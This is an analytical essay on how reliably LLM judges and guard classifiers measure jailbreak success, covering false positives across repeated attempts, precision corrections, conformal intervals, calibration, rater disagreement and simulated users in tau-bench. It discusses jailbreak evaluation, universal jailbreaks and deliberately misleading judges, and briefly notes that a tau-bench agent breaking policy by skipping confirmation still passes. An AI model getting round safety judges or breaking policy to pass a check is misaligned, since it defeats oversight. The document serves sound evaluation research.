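The second judge would be right 92.5% of the time on a balanced sample of all outputs, but 57% of the time on a balanced sample of the first judge's positives. Its accuracy drops because the first judge's positives exclude nearly all the harmless outputs that the second judge classifies correctly, and most of the harmless outputs that remain are ones that both judges mislabel as harmful.

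The near-chance result therefore measures how well judges sort another judge's positives, which is useful because evaluators often use a second judge to check the first one's flags. It does not measure a judge's accuracy on everything an attack produces. It also provides no information about harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, because people never saw them.

Selection may also explain why the study found that answers were no more harmful late in an attack's optimisation than at the start. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only judge-positive answers probably removed many refusals, which would make the early answers look more harmful than they were.

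One result holds despite these objections. Of the labelled answers that StrongREJECT had marked harmful, people considered about 78% harmless. Any success rate calculated from that judge's raw verdicts for these attacks would be far too high.

Some of the judges' apparent errors could also come from differing definitions of harm. The human scale counts partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, whereas HarmBench's criteria exclude vague or very short instances, so a judge could apply its own definition correctly and still not match the human label.

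### The same classifier at 90%

In June 2026, Gao tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labelled outputs and measured 90% accuracy, 0.835 precision and 0.974 sensitivity (recall). Three small general-purpose models, given a short instruction to act as judges, detected only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful outputs.

The weakest of the three judges agreed with people on 57% of outputs, but a judge that always answered "harmless" would have agreed on 55%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate because it does not correct for chance. Gao did not tune the judges' instructions, and all three models are small and old, so these results are weak evidence about the best current judges.

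The classifier's 90% was measured under favourable conditions. The 596 outputs come from the set that Mazeika and colleagues used to develop the classifier. They adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its verdicts matched the human labels well, then trained the classifier to imitate GPT-4. The outputs were also not a random sample, because the team had used a classifier's verdicts to pick equal numbers of positives and negatives.

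That makes the sensitivity look higher than it would be on ordinary attack outputs. Gao's rates imply that the classifier flagged 315 outputs, of which 263 were harmful, and left 281 unflagged, of which 7 were harmful. Suppose the same shares of flagged and unflagged outputs were harmful for an attack where the classifier flags only 100 of 1,000 outputs. About 84 of the flagged outputs would be harmful, and so would about 22 of the 900 unflagged ones, so the classifier's sensitivity would be 79% instead of 97%.

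Both results can hold, because Gao's sample contains easy cases and comes from the classifier's own development, while Schwinn and colleagues used newer models and kept only outputs that one judge had already labelled harmful. My example above shows that selection alone could produce a gap of this size, but we can't tell from the published data how much of the gap it did produce. Human labels for a random sample of all the attack outputs, including those that StrongREJECT marked safe, would help to estimate selection's share.

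Changes in style alone can shift a judge's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that restyling a dataset's outputs made a safety judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. People can also mislead judges deliberately, so a low jailbreak success rate is weaker evidence of safety when someone had a reason to produce it.

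A judge's error rates can also differ between tested models, as in Fiedler's biology tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how two judges often marked safe answers from Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, as harmful because of their distinctive style. It also shows that a comparison between two models can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose both models give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's outputs. If the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured success rate is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each tested model and each jailbreak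 method.

### Multiplying by precision

Gao and Schwinn et al. both suggest correcting a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If a judge flags 30% of outputs and 80% of those flags are correct, 24% of outputs are both flagged and harmful. In one comparison by Schwinn et al., Best-of-N (BoN) had the highest success rate of all the attacks before this correction and the lowest after it.

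The corrected figure leaves out the harm that the judge missed:

reported rate × precision = true rate × sensitivity

Precision is never above 1, so the correction can lower a success rate but never raise it. The next table shows the correction applied to Gao's four judges. People labelled 45.3% of the outputs harmful.

| Judge | Reported rate | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 52.9% | 0.835 | 44.1% |
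| Phi-3.5-mini | 36.2% | 0.810 | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 0.940 | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 0.889 | 2.7% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which has high recall on these outputs. It moves the estimate further from the truth for the other three, and Gao notes that it cannot fix low recall.

The correction also does not transfer to other data, because precision depends on how common harm is. The next table shows what happens when an evaluator applies the precision of 0.835 to new attacks, assuming the HarmBench classifier keeps the sensitivity (97.4%) and specificity (84.0%) implied by Gao's results.

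| True rate | Reported rate | Actual precision | Rate corrected with 0.835 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.24 | 17% |
| 45% | 53% | 0.83 | 44% |
| 80% | 81% | 0.96 | 68% |

The weak attack still looks more than three times as effective as it is, and the strong one now looks worse than before the correction. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity would recover all three rates, provided that both stayed the same.

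BoN's fall from first place to last may be partly due to the correction itself. Precision is the chance that a single flagged output is harmful. If an attack leaves ten flagged outputs for one request, the chance that at least one is harmful can be much higher, and multiplying by precision ignores this.

### The best of many attempts

Many evaluations count a request as broken if the judge flags any one of N attempts. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

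1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at 0.1%, which would be an excellent false positive rate for a single answer, a model that never gives a harmful answer gets these results:

| Attempts per request | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

An attack that makes 10,000 attempts would therefore appear to jailbreak this model on practically every request. The inflation is smaller if the judge's errors are concentrated in a few requests. If they all fell on a tenth of the requests, at a rate of 1% per attempt, 1,000 attempts would produce a false success rate of about 10% instead of 63%. As with other rare behaviour, false positives make up a larger share of recorded successes when the tested model is safer.

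Repeated attempts would raise the success rate even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, an established attack. The study gave its own method 392 tries at each request and GCG only one. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the 89% and 31% figures measure different quantities.

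Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 answers to each with high randomness. The judge marked at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, although with a different judge. Some of the 83% may be false positives, and some of the requests were barely harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). Even so, a new jailbreak should have to beat repeated plain requests with the same number of attempts and the same judge.

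### Requiring several positives

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several positives for each request instead of stopping at the first. Overall, 22% of the positives in their labelled data were real. If each positive has that chance of being real and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 71% with five positives and 92% with ten.

An evaluator can also require several positives before counting a request as broken. With 1,000 attempts and a false positive rate of 0.1%, requiring two positives instead of one lowers the chance of a false success from 63% to 26%. Requiring three lowers it to 8%, and requiring five lowers it to 0.4%. A request that really succeeds on 1% of attempts would still reach five positives about 97% of the time.

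This rule would usually miss a request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. That is acceptable if the question is whether an attack works reliably. If a single harmful answer would be serious enough, it is better for people to read the flagged outputs. Both approaches also depend on errors being independent. A judge that misreads the same kind of answer every time can produce ten false positives from one mistake.

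FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, uses a strict version of this approach. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes tests of 1,500 jailbreaks in five areas, including biology and cyberattacks. To count as "universal" in an area, a jailbreak must work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then 12 of 24 different ones, and finally 54 of the full 72. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and the answer must pass on all three.

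The team checked the judge on 600 human-labelled answers, including many the judge had marked safe, so the check measures missed harm. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. If the judge's errors were independent, a jailbreak that never worked would pass the first stage about once in 55,000 tries. False positives are therefore unlikely to explain the universal jailbreaks the team found.

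Such a high threshold makes missed harm a bigger problem. If the judge missed 23.6% of the harmful answers from every jailbreak, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and usually fail the final stage. In biology, where the judge missed a third of harmful answers, even a jailbreak that worked every time would average only 67%, so a count of zero would be weak evidence of safety. The problem may be smaller in practice, because strong jailbreaks may produce more blatant answers that the judge catches more often.

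Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that the judge's error rates are similar enough across models for comparisons to hold. For missed harmful answers, they can show this only for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their sample included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none were labelled harmful in the final labels, so these data can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses harmful answers from either model. People had at first labelled five of GPT-5.5's answers harmful, and the judge had missed all five, but the labels were changed to harmless after a second reading.

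That second reading covered only the 84 answers where the judge and the first label disagreed. It changed 18 labels and raised agreement from 86% to 89%. Nobody reread the 516 answers where they agreed, so the revision could only raise the judge's measured accuracy, and any mistakes that people and the judge shared remained in the data.

### When judges agree

Using several judges would help if they made different mistakes. To test this, Schwinn and colleagues calculated a concordance score for each answer. If p is the share of judges that mark it harmful, the score is

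1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Concordance among four judges is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for a tie. Average concordance on a request did not reliably predict the judges' accuracy, and on several requests they were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong.

The preselection probably makes agreement look less useful than it is, since answers that have fooled one judge are more likely to fool others. But HarmBench also shows shared errors, in a sample that wasn't preselected this way. Mazeika and colleagues trained a second classifier from a different base model, using half of the first one's training data. The two made 41 and 51 errors on about 600 outputs, including 26 on the same outputs. If the errors had been independent, only three or four would have overlapped. Mazeika and colleagues considered the classifiers distinct enough for attackers to optimise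 against one and report results from the other, but the first would repeat about half of the second's errors.

Schwinn and colleagues released two datasets based on their labels. One of them, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. To check whether such answers are hard for judges in general, the team selected answers using three judges and tested the fourth on them. When exactly one of the three was right, the fourth was right only 34% to 45% of the time. A shared bias could produce this result even if the answers are not intrinsically difficult. If all the judges lean towards marking answers harmful, the set will consist mostly of harmless answers, and the fourth judge will get those wrong too.

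ReliableBench keeps the 41 of the 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. The team used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement, so part of the gain is luck. If each request had about 27 labelled answers, as in the balanced data, picking the best 41 could add 4 to 9 percentage points even if all 100 were equally hard to judge. Dropping the other 59 also changes what the benchmark measures, because a model that can be jailbroken only on requests whose answers are hard to judge would look safe on ReliableBench.

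## Intervals for a single judge rating: the conformal prediction study

The corrections so far improve a judge's average. An evaluator may also need to know how far to trust the judge's rating of one answer, for example when deciding which transcripts people should read. Conformal prediction puts an interval around a single rating, using a human-labelled sample and very few assumptions. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three judges.

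### The algorithm

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Have people and the judge rate the same n items.
2. For each item, calculate the error, which is the absolute difference between the two ratings.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. Call this error q.
4. For a new item, the interval runs from the judge's rating minus q to the judge's rating plus q.

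With 99 labelled items and a 90% target, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest error sets the width. If that error is 1.2 points and the judge rates a new answer 3.5, the interval is 2.3 to 4.7.

This works because, if the new item is the same kind as the 99 labelled ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the human rating. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, and its errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, but a bad judge gets wide intervals. With fewer than nine labelled items, the required rank is higher than the number of errors, so the interval has to cover the whole scale.

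This version gives every item an interval of the same width. Sheng and colleagues compared nine methods, most of which vary the width using the probabilities the judge assigned to each possible rating. They preferred R2CCP, which trains a small neural network to predict how likely the human rating is to fall at each point on the scale. It keeps the parts of the scale where that likelihood is above a threshold set by the labelled items, and joins them into one interval.

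### Widths and coverage

The study used 1,600 news summaries (SummEval) and 1,400 dialogue summaries (DialSumm), which three people had rated from 1 to 5 for four qualities. It also used four sets of about 200 reasoning answers each. The judges were GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Half of each set served as the labelled sample and the other half as the test, over 30 random splits. These are the R2CCP results for GPT-4o mini with a 90% target:

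| Items rated | Average width (points) | Coverage | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| News summaries: fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| News summaries: relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% | 93.4% |
| News summaries: coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| Reasoning: e-SNLI | 1.75 | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Reasoning: GSM8K | 2.15 | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| Reasoning: DROP | 2.43 | 84.7% | 89.2% |
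| Reasoning: CosmosQA | 2.96 | 85.9% | 89.5% |

A scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points long, so the coherence intervals cover about two thirds of it. The other two judges had similar coherence intervals, of 2.3 and 2.4 points. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found the same pattern on SummEval, where interval width depended much more on the quality being rated than on the choice of judge. Wider intervals also mostly went with larger errors, so width is useful for choosing items for human review. *CS-WCP* (2026) recommends treating a very wide interval as an abstention.

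Coverage on the reasoning answers was too low before rounding. Some methods, as implemented, more likely failed to meet the conditions of the guarantee than had too few answers to work with, as Sheng and colleagues suggest. The guarantee holds on average for any number of labelled items, and another of the nine methods covered only 69% to 79% over the 30 splits. The methods that fell short may have used the same items to train the predictor and to rank its errors.

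### Rounding and midpoints

The human ratings are whole numbers for the reasoning answers and multiples of one third for the summaries, where the reference is an average of three people's ratings. Sheng and colleagues therefore move each end of an interval to a possible rating. This never lowers coverage, because moving an end inwards removes no possible rating and moving it outwards can only add one.

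The extra coverage makes the intervals less informative, which the average width hardly reflects. On a whole-number scale, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3. Rounded to 2 to 4, it contains three ratings but is only 0.3 points wider.

The study also tried replacing the judge's rating with the midpoint of the interval. For the fluency of news summaries, this cut GPT-4o mini's average error from 1.98 points to 0.49. Most of that gain probably comes from using the labelled items to correct a consistent bias in the judge's ratings.

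For the reasoning answers, the interval midpoint had a larger average error than the raw rating in 18 of 24 combinations of judge, instructions and dataset. This doesn't support Sheng and colleagues' description of midpoints as consistently less biased. With the DeepSeek judge on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, using the midpoint raised the average error from 0.63 to 1.05 under one set of instructions. The midpoint of a wide interval is near the middle of the scale, which is a poor estimate when most answers are clearly right or clearly wrong.

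### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over all items, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of item. Suppose 950 of 1,000 transcripts are harmless and 50 are dangerous. Intervals that contain the human rating for 900 of the harmless transcripts and none of the dangerous ones have 90% coverage. An evaluator who cares about the dangerous transcripts needs a separate labelled sample of them.

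The guaranteed coverage is also an average over the labelled samples that one might have drawn. With a particular sample of 99 items, the true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 999 items, the range is about 88% to 92%.

Finally, the new items must be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which means that shuffling the two groups together would make no statistical difference. Sheng and colleagues tested a case that breaks this condition by using labelled news summaries to set intervals for dialogue summaries. The judge and the four qualities stayed the same, but GPT-4o mini's coverage for consistency fell to 18%, or 31% after rounding. The intervals were about half a point wide when based on news summaries, compared with 1.8 points when based on dialogue summaries. Attacks that produce unusual outputs could cause a similar failure.

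### Wide intervals and a precise average

A judge's average rating can be precise even when the intervals for single items are wide. Suppose a judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. A 90% interval for one item is plus or minus 1.64 points, which is nearly useless on a five-point scale. But over 1,000 items the errors mostly cancel, and the judge's average is within about 0.06 points of the human average 95% of the time.

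If the judge also rates every item 0.3 points too high, the interval for one item grows only slightly, to plus or minus 1.72 points, but the average is wrong by five times its apparent margin of error. Prediction-powered inference with 99 labelled items would remove the bias and give a margin of about 0.21 points.

### Calibrating stated probabilities

Many judges give a yes/no verdict and a probability instead of a rating. A reliability diagram shows whether these probabilities are calibrated in the forecasting sense. It groups verdicts by confidence and plots the share correct in each group against the group's average confidence. For a calibrated judge, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence.

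The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 800 verdicts with 97% confidence, of which 85% are correct, and 200 with 70% confidence, of which 65% are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6 percentage points.

Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the log-odds by a single number, T, chosen to make the labelled verdicts as probable as possible. With T = 2, a confidence of 97% becomes 85% and one of 70% becomes 60%, and the ECE falls to about 1 point. A confidence of 50% stays at 50%, so the verdicts don't change. For the same reason, temperature scaling can't correct a judge that leans towards one answer.

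Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling but needs more labels, since it estimates a whole curve. It replaces each score with the frequency observed in the labelled sample, adjusted so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. If four equally large groups, in order of increasing score, are harmful 50%, 60%, 55% and 85% of the time, the middle two are out of order, so both become their average, 57.5%. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) used isotonic regression to align judges' ratings with human ones.

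### Overconfident safety classifiers

Guard models are classifiers that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. Most predictions from models such as Llama-Guard and WildGuard had a confidence of 90% to 100%, but they were wrong much more often than those confidence levels imply. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for answers (MD-Judge).

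Under jailbreak attacks, the guards were generally less well calibrated on prompts than on answers. WildGuard's ECE on jailbreak prompts was 34.9%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 92.8%. An F1 that high implies an accuracy of at least 86%, so overconfidence can explain at most about 13 of the 35 percentage points. If both figures are right, WildGuard must have been underconfident on many of these prompts.

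Calibration on answers depended on which model had written them. Llama-Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on Llama 2's answers to 49.4% on Solar's. When another test replaced the answers with a blank space, Llama-Guard 3 gave the blanks an average 63% probability of being safe after harmless prompts but only 16% after harmful ones. It was partly judging the prompt, which is a serious flaw in a tool for deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded.

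Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on one small dataset and applied it to the other datasets. This lowered the average ECE on answers by at most 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards and raised it by 3.1 points for MD-Judge.

Poor calibration was still common in 2026. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the ECE of language models used as moderators ranged from 12.7% to 36.8%, and the model with the lowest ECE missed the most harmful content. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for its own guard and says that the confidence scores of strong classifiers such as Qwen3Guard are less reliable. It also measures the share of verdicts that are wrong despite a confidence above 90%, which is more relevant than ECE when people review only the uncertain cases.

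Reasoning before the verdict can make miscalibration harder to correct. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) used a single temperature to lower the expected calibration error (ECE) of a guard that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. But 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons first were practically 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold.

### When competent people disagree

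All these methods need a true rating for comparison. In SummEval, this rating is the average of three people's ratings, and three other people would have produced a different average. If individual ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average of three has a standard error of 0.46. Even a judge that always gave the average rating of all possible raters would need an interval of about plus or minus 0.76 points for 90% coverage.

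Sheng and colleagues also put conformal intervals around the rating of one randomly chosen person. On SummEval, these were 0.7 to 2.0 points wide, roughly as wide as the judges' intervals. The comparison somewhat favours the person, because their own rating is part of the average.

Other comparisons favour the judge. A label pooled from several people is less noisy than one person's rating, so a judge can agree with it more often than two people agree with each other, even if the judge is no better than either person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that judges often appeared to match or beat people for reasons like this. When it compared judges and people with the pooled label on equal terms, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

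Pooling also assumes that each person has a single rating in mind. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where one person finds several ratings reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic if it is sincere but harmless if it is ironic. Most studies force raters to choose one option. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

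Forced choices can hide the difference between two very different comments, assuming that raters who accept both options pick one at random:

| | Raters who accept only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Choose "toxic" if forced | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Comment B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets (the options each rater considers reasonable) only if the task includes a rule for what to choose when several options are reasonable, such as picking "maybe".

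This affects the choice of judge because people and models may resolve the same ambiguity differently. Suppose everyone accepts both labels for a comment, but 80% of people choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. A judge that also accepts both labels but picks "toxic" agrees with only 20% of them, while a judge that accepts only "not toxic" agrees with 80%. Yet a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic would be better off with the first judge.

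Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a judge by forced-choice agreement could give a result up to 31% worse than selecting it by response sets. In their toxicity example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced choice and Mistral Small ranked second from last, but Mistral Small ranked first by response sets.

That reversal depends on an assumption. The toxicity data contain only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume a probability, β, that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In one analysis with five judges, they varied β and measured how often each judge led to the same decision as the human ratings, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label:

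| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Mistral Small's rise from 6% to 100% as more comments count as toxic is what one would expect from a judge that marks nearly every comment as toxic. The example shows that the definition of agreement can reverse a ranking, but not that Mistral Small is the better judge of toxicity. To find out, evaluators could ask a small group of raters for both kinds of answer and estimate β directly.

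A clearer rating task may also reduce the number of ratings needed for new data. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an ambiguous one.

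## Customer-service agents tested with simulated and real users

The corrections so far deal with errors in the judge. Errors in the simulated user change the conversation itself, so relabelling transcripts cannot remove them. Customer-service tests are well suited to measuring these errors because a program can check the outcome without a judge, and people can play the customer in the same tasks. Two studies did this in 2026.

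### A simulated customer

Both studies used τ-bench (tau-bench), a test of AI agents that serve customers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer with private instructions. The agent can read the company's policy and use tools to search and change a database, but it learns what the customer wants only by talking to them.

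In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. In the instructions, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome and searches the agent's messages for required information. In this example, the agent passes if its only change to the database was to return the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that rounded to "$54" would fail, but one that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would pass, even though it broke the policy.

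Each task needs instructions that allow only one outcome, so Yao and colleagues tried out each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote the ambiguous ones. When they read 40 failed conversations with GPT-4o as the agent, they still traced four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions.

They also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

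pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only 2%, so there must be many tasks on which the agent nearly always succeeded and others on which it nearly always failed. This matters below.

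Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated customer may reason badly, forget things or accept the agent's suggestion without checking it. They argue that real customers do this too. Even if so, the agent's success rate may differ between simulated and real customers.

### People in the customer's place

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) began by testing how much the choice of simulated user affects the agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each of four simulated users. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

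The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for the 8.9-point gap between the two Claude models. The gap remains statistically significant after adjusting for the fact that it is the largest of six possible gaps. It may have arisen because Sonnet 4.5 is better at playing the customer, or because it saw τ-bench tasks in training.

To compare simulated customers with people, the team ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the shop tasks by number of successes (0 to 5) and picked three from each group, for a total of 18. People then played the customer with the same agent, each doing four tasks. The team removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions. They recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age group and dialect or country.

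To compare the results, Seshadri and colleagues adapted the expected calibration error, treating each difficulty level as a group:

calibration gap = Σ w_i × |success with people_i − success with simulated users_i|

Here w_i is the share of human conversations at level i.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
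| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India (aged 18–34) | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya (aged 18–34) | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria (aged 18–34) | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference in success between the two American dialect groups was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the differences between countries were not. All the Standard American English speakers in the analysis were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between these groups.

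The success rate depends on the user as well as the agent. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Some of the people's mistakes may be ones that real customers make. Others may happen because participants were acting out someone else's shopping list for a study, which real customers don't have to do.

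### Why similar averages are weak evidence

With simulated users, the agent's average success on the 18 tasks was 50%, because the team chose equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average with American participants looks close, at 45.2%.

The individual levels agree much less well. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it never succeeded with simulated users, and with 39.0% of people on tasks where it succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time.

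The published averages also constrain the gaps at the other four levels. If all six levels have about the same weight, a calibration gap of 15.1 means that the absolute gaps add up to about 91 points. The two levels above account for 52 of these. Nearly all of the remaining 39 must come from people doing worse than simulated users, or the overall average would not be 45.2%. So simulated users made the agent look 31 points worse at one level and a total of about 60 points better at the other five. In the overall average, the first error cancels about half of the second.

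The overall error depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Without the bottom-level tasks, for example, the same simulated users would overstate the agent's success by about 12 points.

### Regression to the mean in the difficulty groups

The calibration gap has the opposite weakness, because it would be above zero even if simulated users behaved exactly like people. One reason is regression to the mean. An agent that fails a task five times out of five may be incapable of it, or the task may be fairly hard and the agent unlucky. Choosing tasks that the agent failed every time favors those where it was unlucky, so on average it will do better on them the next time, whoever plays the customer.

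If true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a task with c successes in five runs has an expected success rate of (c + 1)/7 in new runs.

| Successes in five runs | Rate used for the group | Expected rate in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The average absolute difference between the last two columns is 8.6 points, although nothing has changed except luck.

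Random error also increases the average calibration gap, because each level has only three tasks and 15 simulated conversations, and taking absolute values prevents overestimates at one level from cancelling underestimates at another. With about 150 human conversations per level, even a perfect simulator would have an average gap of about 11 points.

That figure is probably too high for these tasks. The pass^8 result above suggests that many of them almost always succeed or almost always fail, so chance affects their results less. The success rate on the 18 tasks also varied less between repeated simulations than an even spread of true rates would imply. If most true rates are close to 0 or 1, even a perfect simulator would show a gap of about 7 points. The 15.1-point gap for American participants should therefore be compared with roughly 7 to 11 points, not with zero.

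Regression to the mean explains part of the contrast at the bottom level, where new runs would be expected to succeed 4% to 14% of the time and people achieved 30.8%. It can't explain the fall from 60% to 39%, because it should hardly change a success rate that close to the middle. Random error could explain much of that fall, since the 60% comes from only three tasks.

Another of the study's findings may be entirely due to chance. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks again, 11 moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as evidence that difficulty is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but about 10 or 11 tasks would be expected to move if they repeated the five runs with the same prompt. They also gave the simulated user a name and city from a particular country. Because they reset the difficulty levels after each change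 of prompt, the changes in calibration gap that they report for all these versions include the effect of this movement between levels.

The problem is easy to fix by choosing tasks with one set of runs and measuring the simulated success rate with another. Yao and colleagues put the cost of a conversation at about $0.61 in 2024, so 20 new runs of each of the 18 tasks would have cost about $220.

### 451 people and 31 simulated users

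Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested GPT-5.2 as the agent on all 165 τ-bench tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States and collected three separate batches of human conversations, each with one conversation per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users.

Their difficulty groups are less exposed to regression to the mean because they are based on the agent's average success with all 31 simulated users. Luck in a few runs therefore has little effect on which group a task falls into.

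To measure how closely a simulated user resembles people, they built an index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores, of which four cover behaviour (style, how the user gives information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors). One covers agreement with people's ratings of the agent in a survey, and one is 100 × (1 − calibration gap). For each behaviour, with M as the simulated user's figure and H as the human one,

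similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3% of people's. The similarity is 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of 7.

The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while comparing the batches of people with each other gave 92.7. Simulated users clearly behave differently from people, but the size of the gap depends on what the index counts. One component is how often messages contain a dash, which is a good way to recognise a language model but is unlikely to affect whether a customer gets a refund.

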